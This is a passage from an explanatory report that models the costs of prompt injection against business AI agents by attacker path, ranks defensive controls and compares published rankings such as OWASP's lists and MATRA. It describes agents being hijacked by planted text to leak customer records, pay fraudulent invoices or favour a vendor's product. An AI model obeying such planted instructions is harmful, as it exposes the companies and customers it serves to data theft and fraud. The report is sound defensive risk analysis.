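On these assumptions, customers make two attempts a year and succeed once in 25 years. Criminals using suppliers' mailboxes also make two attempts a year but succeed once in ten years. Insiders make only one attempt every two years but succeed about once in seven years, because they know which file to ask for and can test their text on the company's own agent. Insiders account for $45,000 of the $69,300 total.

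If only one employee in 100,000 tries each year, instead of one in 10,000, the expected loss from insiders falls to $4,500. Supplier email then moves into first place, with customer tickets close behind, and insiders drop to last. The higher rate means one attempt every two years and the lower rate means one every 20 years, and we can't tell from the research on insiders which is closer to the truth. Insiders would rank last at any rate below about one employee in 37,500.

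The 30 percent chance of success is almost as uncertain. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, attackers who knew the exact task did no better on average than those who didn't. If insiders succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the expected loss from their attacks would be $7,500, which would also rank them last.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for such doubts by asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers. A computer then draws a value from each range at random, calculates the loss and repeats this many times. For the invented company, suppose each attempt rate could be anywhere from a tenth to ten times its assumed value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, insiders are the best guess for first place, but they would come first in only about 61 percent of draws, and the other two paths would split the rest almost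 equally.

The company's own history won't quickly show which insider rate is right. The chance of going five years without a successful attack by any of the three paths would be about 23 percent with the higher rate and about 46 percent with the lower one. Five years without a successful attack would therefore favour the lower rate by only two to one.

Checking real content would help, but staff would have to check a lot of it. If they found no injections in 10,000 random tickets, there could still be up to about 60 attempts a year, with an expected loss of $360,000. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 tickets, a year and a half's worth, and find no injections.

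### Common attacks and costly attacks

Soo Hoo's main criticism of annual loss expectancy is that it can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A company may survive the small losses but not a large one.

Suppose employees of the same company also make 500 small purchases a year with an assistant's help. One purchase in 20 involves text that a vendor has planted to promote itself, the text changes the choice 30 percent of the time, and each wrong choice wastes $1,000. These inputs, also invented, give an expected loss of $7,500 a year, the same as for insiders with a 5 percent chance of success. But the vendors would succeed seven or eight times a year and barely affect the budget, while the insiders would succeed once in 40 years and cost the company $300,000.

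Averages also hide the worst cases. If one data leak in 100 cost $50 million and the rest cost $300,000, the average would be about $800,000, and the expected losses from tickets and insiders would each be more than two and a half times as high. The bribery of support workers at Coinbase, which cost $355 million, suggests that leaks on this scale are possible. Few companies have had enough incidents to estimate how often such large leaks happen.

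The paths below therefore have separate entries for likelihood and severity. The evidence is "good" if researchers have found many real attempts, "fair" if there are some real cases or close parallels, and "weak" if it is mainly demonstrations.

| Path, most frequent first | Likelihood of attempts | Usual severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor self-promotion | High | Mild, though a large contract could be at stake | Good on attempts, weak on effects |
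| Strangers and customers through open channels | Moderate for strangers, unknown for customers | Anything from a nuisance to a leak of all customer records | Fair for strangers, weak for customers |
| Compromised partners | Low per message | Severe where the agent can pay or change bank details | Fair, mostly from fraud against clerks |
| Insiders | Probably low | Severe where the agent can open restricted records | Weak |

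This order ranks sources by number of attempts. If they were ranked by loss per success, vendors would be last, and compromised partners and insiders would probably be near the top. Customers could rank as high, because the size of a leak depends more on what the agent can open than on who planted the text. In the invented company, a customer and an insider each cause a $300,000 loss because both reach the same records.

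The most important path also depends on the agent's job.

| Agent | Most likely source of attempts | Path to worry about most | Evidence for that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Strangers and vendors | Strangers, who can reach every mailbox | Fair: real fraud emails contain instructions for assistants |
| Support agent | Customers | Customers | Weak: demonstrations only |
| Accounts-payable agent | Strangers posing as suppliers | Compromised partners | Fair: common against clerks, no confirmed case against an agent |
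| Coding agent on public projects | Strangers | Strangers | Fair: one confirmed theft, at Cline |
| CV screener | Applicants | Applicants, though the harm is usually mild | Weak: a few texts on public web pages |
| Assistant that compares products | Vendors | Vendors | Good on attempts, weak on effects |
| Agent that searches internal files | Insiders, and staff who unknowingly save a stranger's text | Insiders | Weak: demonstrations only |

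A company that uses only a support agent should worry most about its customers because they can write to the agent whenever they like, even though the evidence on them is weak and known cases are lacking. A company whose agent pays invoices should worry most about compromised partners, because attacks through them already have thousands of victims a year and need little change to work on an agent.

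### Which controls to buy first

The same arithmetic can rank controls. If a control cut the chance of success by 80 percent on all three of the invented company's paths, it would save $55,440 of the $69,300. Halving the number of insider attempts would save $22,500. With the lower insider rate, the two controls would save $23,040 and $2,250. Changing the insider rate reversed the order of the paths, but the broad control saves more whatever the attempt rates are, because 80 percent of the total loss is always more than half the loss from one path.

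To save as much as halving insider attempts, the broad control would only have to cut attack success by about a third with the original inputs, or by about 8 percent with the lower insider rate. So a company can choose sensibly between these two controls without knowing how many of its employees would plant instructions.

Cutting attackers' success rate by 80 percent is optimistic for any one control, but possible. On PromptArmor's benchmark, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would cut it by 77 percent. That figure covers only one set of attacks, though, and an employee who can practise on the new model may find wording that works.

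Savings from several controls can't just be added together. After an 80 percent cut, insiders would cause only $9,000 of losses a year, so halving their attempts would save $4,500 instead of $22,500. A seller who calculates each product's benefit as if the company had no other defenses will overstate the benefit of the whole set. Schneier on Security's *Security ROI* (2008) advises companies to use the seller's framework with their own numbers.

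The savings also limit what each control is worth. Confirming changes of bank details by phone affects only the supplier path, but it can still be worth the cost. Suppose the calls prevent 90 percent of that path's losses, or $11,070 a year. If the company handles 200 changes a year and each call takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour, the calls cost about $1,700 a year. A broad control that saved $55,440 but cost $60,000 would be a worse purchase, at least for a company that cares only about the average year.

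The table ranks the main controls by how many attack paths they affect and how well they are likely to work once attackers adapt. The ratings are judgements based on the tests and fraud-prevention practice already described.

| Control, in order of priority | Vendors | Strangers and customers | Compromised partners | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and few outbound channels | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
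| Payment limits and call-backs | Weak | Strong for payments | Strong for payments | Partial |
| A more resistant model, with filters | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Human approval of risky actions | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Full logs of what the agent read and did | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Supplier contracts | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Checks on who sent an email | None | Strong against impostors | None | None |

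Narrow permissions rank first because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model, and they reduce both the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss if it does. A model that resists planted instructions affects just as many attack paths, but the company can't predict which new wording will get through.

Human approval ranks lower because people miss a lot, as Yan's experiment found. It is most useful for a few large decisions, so it works best with payment limits that send only those decisions to a person.

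No technical control in the table does much about vendors, so the best protection is probably an ordinary purchasing rule, such as requiring competing bids above a certain price. Accepting the risk may be reasonable for cheap subscriptions.

### How published rankings compare

OWASP, the security non-profit, publishes the best-known rankings. Its list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), starts with "goal hijack", in which planted text changes what an agent is trying to do. Tool misuse is second, abuse of identity and privileges is third, and rogue agents are tenth. The examples include EchoLeak for goal hijack and Amazon Q for tool misuse.

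The list ranks types of failure rather than attackers. A customer's ticket, an email from a hijacked supplier and a colleague's shared document could all cause a goal hijack. Developers can use it to check for types of failure they have overlooked, but it won't help a company decide whether customers or employees deserve more attention.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, although expert opinion and incident records differed widely on it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. A ranking based on incidents alone would have left prompt injection out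 of the top ten.

OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That may be part of the explanation, but the count would also be low if attackers made few attempts or if attacks went unnoticed. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so they are a poor source for attacks on agents that companies configured themselves. The gap between the vote and the record is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

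Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) provide the closest published counterpart to the scoring above in *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent. Their example is a developer who works alone on a booking platform and uses the agent OpenClaw to answer customers' email. They considered a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents, and judged the customer the most realistic attacker. The example has no insiders because the developer has no staff.

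Each attack's score, from 1 to 9, combines its likelihood and impact, which are each rated from low to high. To steal customer records, an attacker must get the agent to obey planted instructions and get the data out. Each step is rated as likely as its easiest route, and the whole attack is rated as likely as its harder step. With default settings, the attack scores 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send the data by email or in an image address. Limiting who the agent can email and removing web addresses from its answers lowers the score to 3, although the agent is as likely to obey as before.

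The low final score applies only if the attacker isn't on the list of permitted recipients. A support agent has to reply to the customer who wrote to it, so in the hotel example the stolen prices would go to an approved address. That company would also need to limit which records the agent can open.

Van hamme and colleagues give a score of 9 to an attack that costs the invented company only $12,000 a year, partly because they define likelihood differently. They first exclude attackers who lack a motive or a way in. For the rest, they compare the attacker's skill with the skill the attack needs and ask whether existing controls would stop it. The score therefore shows how easy the attack would be for a customer who tried it, but not how many customers would try.

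A review of 100 agents, described in Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), ranks products by exposure instead. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer's screen were the most exposed, because they combine many entry points and broad access with weak defences. This fits the evidence from Cline, though the review did not measure who attacks these agents.

These rankings count different things, but their advice on controls is similar. OWASP (2026) recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. Van hamme and colleagues also prefer limits on the agent to filters on its input, and Tech Times says the most effective step is to reduce the damage an agent can do. This agreement lends some support to putting permissions first, although the recommendations rest more on expert judgement than on measured losses.

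### Would a plain ordering be safer?

Many security specialists distrust calculations like these. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a critique of a well-known method for estimating losses, questions whether splitting a large problem into smaller ones makes the answer more accurate if each part still needs a guess. Often it doesn't, because the errors can multiply. If three of the four factors could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. Schneier on Security adds that the arithmetic is unreliable for rare and expensive events, where a tenfold change in a guessed probability justifies a tenfold change in spending. An attack through the insider path is one such event.

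Ranking risks as high, medium or low avoids suspicious dollar figures, but it needs the same guesses and makes them harder to see. It can also put risks in the wrong order. On MATRA's grid, low likelihood and high impact score 3, while moderate likelihood and moderate impact score 4. Suppose the company uses those scores and calls anything under a 5 percent chance per year "low" and any loss above $200,000 "high". The customer-ticket path, with a 4 percent chance of losing $300,000, scores 3. A path with a 6 percent chance of losing $30,000 scores 4 if the company counts both as moderate. The grid then ranks an expected annual loss of $1,800 above one of $12,000.

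*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the least likely events are the most harmful. Prompt injection seems to follow that pattern, since vendors' attempts are frequent and mild while insiders' are rare and severe. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that little research has rigorously tested whether the matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes similar criticisms, but its authors are developing a quantitative alternative. None of these papers proves that a calculation with guessed inputs leads to better decisions.

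*Sidebar #4*, a practitioner's guide, advises against starting with numbers, though it accepts that they help security staff argue for a budget against colleagues who bring forecasts. That is reasonable for a small company with one agent, which can list who can write to the agent and what it could do for them. The calculation becomes worthwhile when a company has several agents and can't afford every control, because it shows which guesses would change the decision.

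The company should then report its estimates only as precisely as it knows them. The $300 difference between supplier email and customer tickets is meaningless, but a manager who sees $12,300 listed above $12,000 may think it matters. It would be more accurate to say that each path probably costs between $1,000 and $100,000 a year, and that inexpensive limits on the agent's permissions are a good investment almost anywhere in that range.
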